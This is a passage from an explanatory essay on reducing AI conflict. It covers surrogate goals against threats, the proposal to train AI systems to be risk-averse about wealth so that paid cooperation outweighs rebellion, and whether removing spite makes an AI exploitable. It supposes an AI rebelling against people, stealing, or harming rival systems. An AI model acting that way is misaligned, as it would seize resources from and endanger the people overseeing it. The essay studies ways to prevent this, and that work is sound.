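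Readiness to carry out threats may call for different measures. Clifton and colleagues suggest giving the people who supervise AI systems a manual on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage. They also discuss surrogate goals, which involve designing an AI to respond to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as if it were a threat against what its overseer cares about. If the threat failed and an opponent carried it out, the opponent would only simulate some clouds. This could work against an opponent that used threats to get its way, but a spiteful one would have less reason to accept the harmless substitute.

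### Training AI to avoid risk

Developers could also try to give AI systems a trait that makes settlements easier. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that whether an AI attacks people depends on how much it expects to gain from cooperation compared with conflict. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes making cooperation more attractive by training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources and then paying them to cooperate.

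Forethought's ideal is a system whose utility from wealth *w* is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

Utility rises quickly at first but never reaches 1, and a larger α makes it level off sooner. Suppose α is 0.01 when wealth is measured in dollars, and the AI thinks a rebellion would have a 50 per cent chance of winning it the universe. Rebellion is then worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it *x* dollars, cooperation is worth 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)). An offer of about $394 would make cooperation more attractive. This is equivalent to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10 per cent a year. A risk-neutral AI would want more than half the universe to cooperate.

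The training would not have to be precise. If α were 10,000 times smaller, the necessary offer would be about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Forethought thinks the work of a very capable system could easily justify that. But an AI that is too risk-averse might prefer a nearly certain theft of $10 to a less certain payment of $394. The plan also fails if the AI is more confident of winning a rebellion than of being paid. Forethought therefore sees it mainly as a way to deal with systems that are not yet overwhelmingly powerful, including those that would become so later in training.

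Risk aversion should also help AI systems to settle with each other. Suppose two systems with α = 0.01 dispute $1,000, and each has an even chance of winning it in a fight that destroys nothing. Each would prefer any certain share above about $69 to fighting, so almost any division would be better for both.

Risk aversion about wealth would not necessarily restrain a spiteful system. With $500, a system with a risk-aversion coefficient of α = 0.01 already has more than 99 per cent of the utility it can get from wealth. If its satisfaction from hurting a rival has no such limit, it may value further payments less than a chance to do more harm. Forethought accepts that real systems' preferences will depend on more than wealth, but hopes that even a rough tendency to prefer safe payments would be useful. It also expects a system with the ideal form of risk aversion to keep it after reflection.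 If so, agents' tendency to protect their goals could preserve caution as well as spite.

### Whether a less spiteful AI is easier to exploit

Spite has some value in a negotiation, so removing it could leave an agent worse off. In the earlier model of war, a spite of 0.5 raised the smallest share a side would accept from 0.4 of the prize to 0.467. If an AI's opponent can make one final offer and knows whether the AI is spiteful, removing the AI's spite could reduce its share by nearly 7 per cent of the prize. If the AI represents people's interests, those people would bear the loss.

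Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small, because opponents may not know how spiteful the AI is, or may have fixed their demands before finding out. They add that if the AI is misaligned, people have less reason to worry about others exploiting it. Less spite could even strengthen aligned systems by helping them form alliances against misaligned ones. Overall, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

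Their point about ignorance will weaken if AI systems learn to read each other's preferences. A visible rule like the one that deterred Alice could then discourage cheating without the need for spite. Such a rule would not fully replace spite in a dispute over how to divide a prize, where the spiteful side gets more because it actually prefers fighting to a low offer.

Risk aversion could make an AI much easier to exploit. An opponent who knew that an AI would settle for $69 could offer it $70 and keep the other $930. Forethought's proposal concerns the AI's own wealth, so an AI bargaining with its owner's money would not need to be as risk-averse if training had taught it to treat the two differently.
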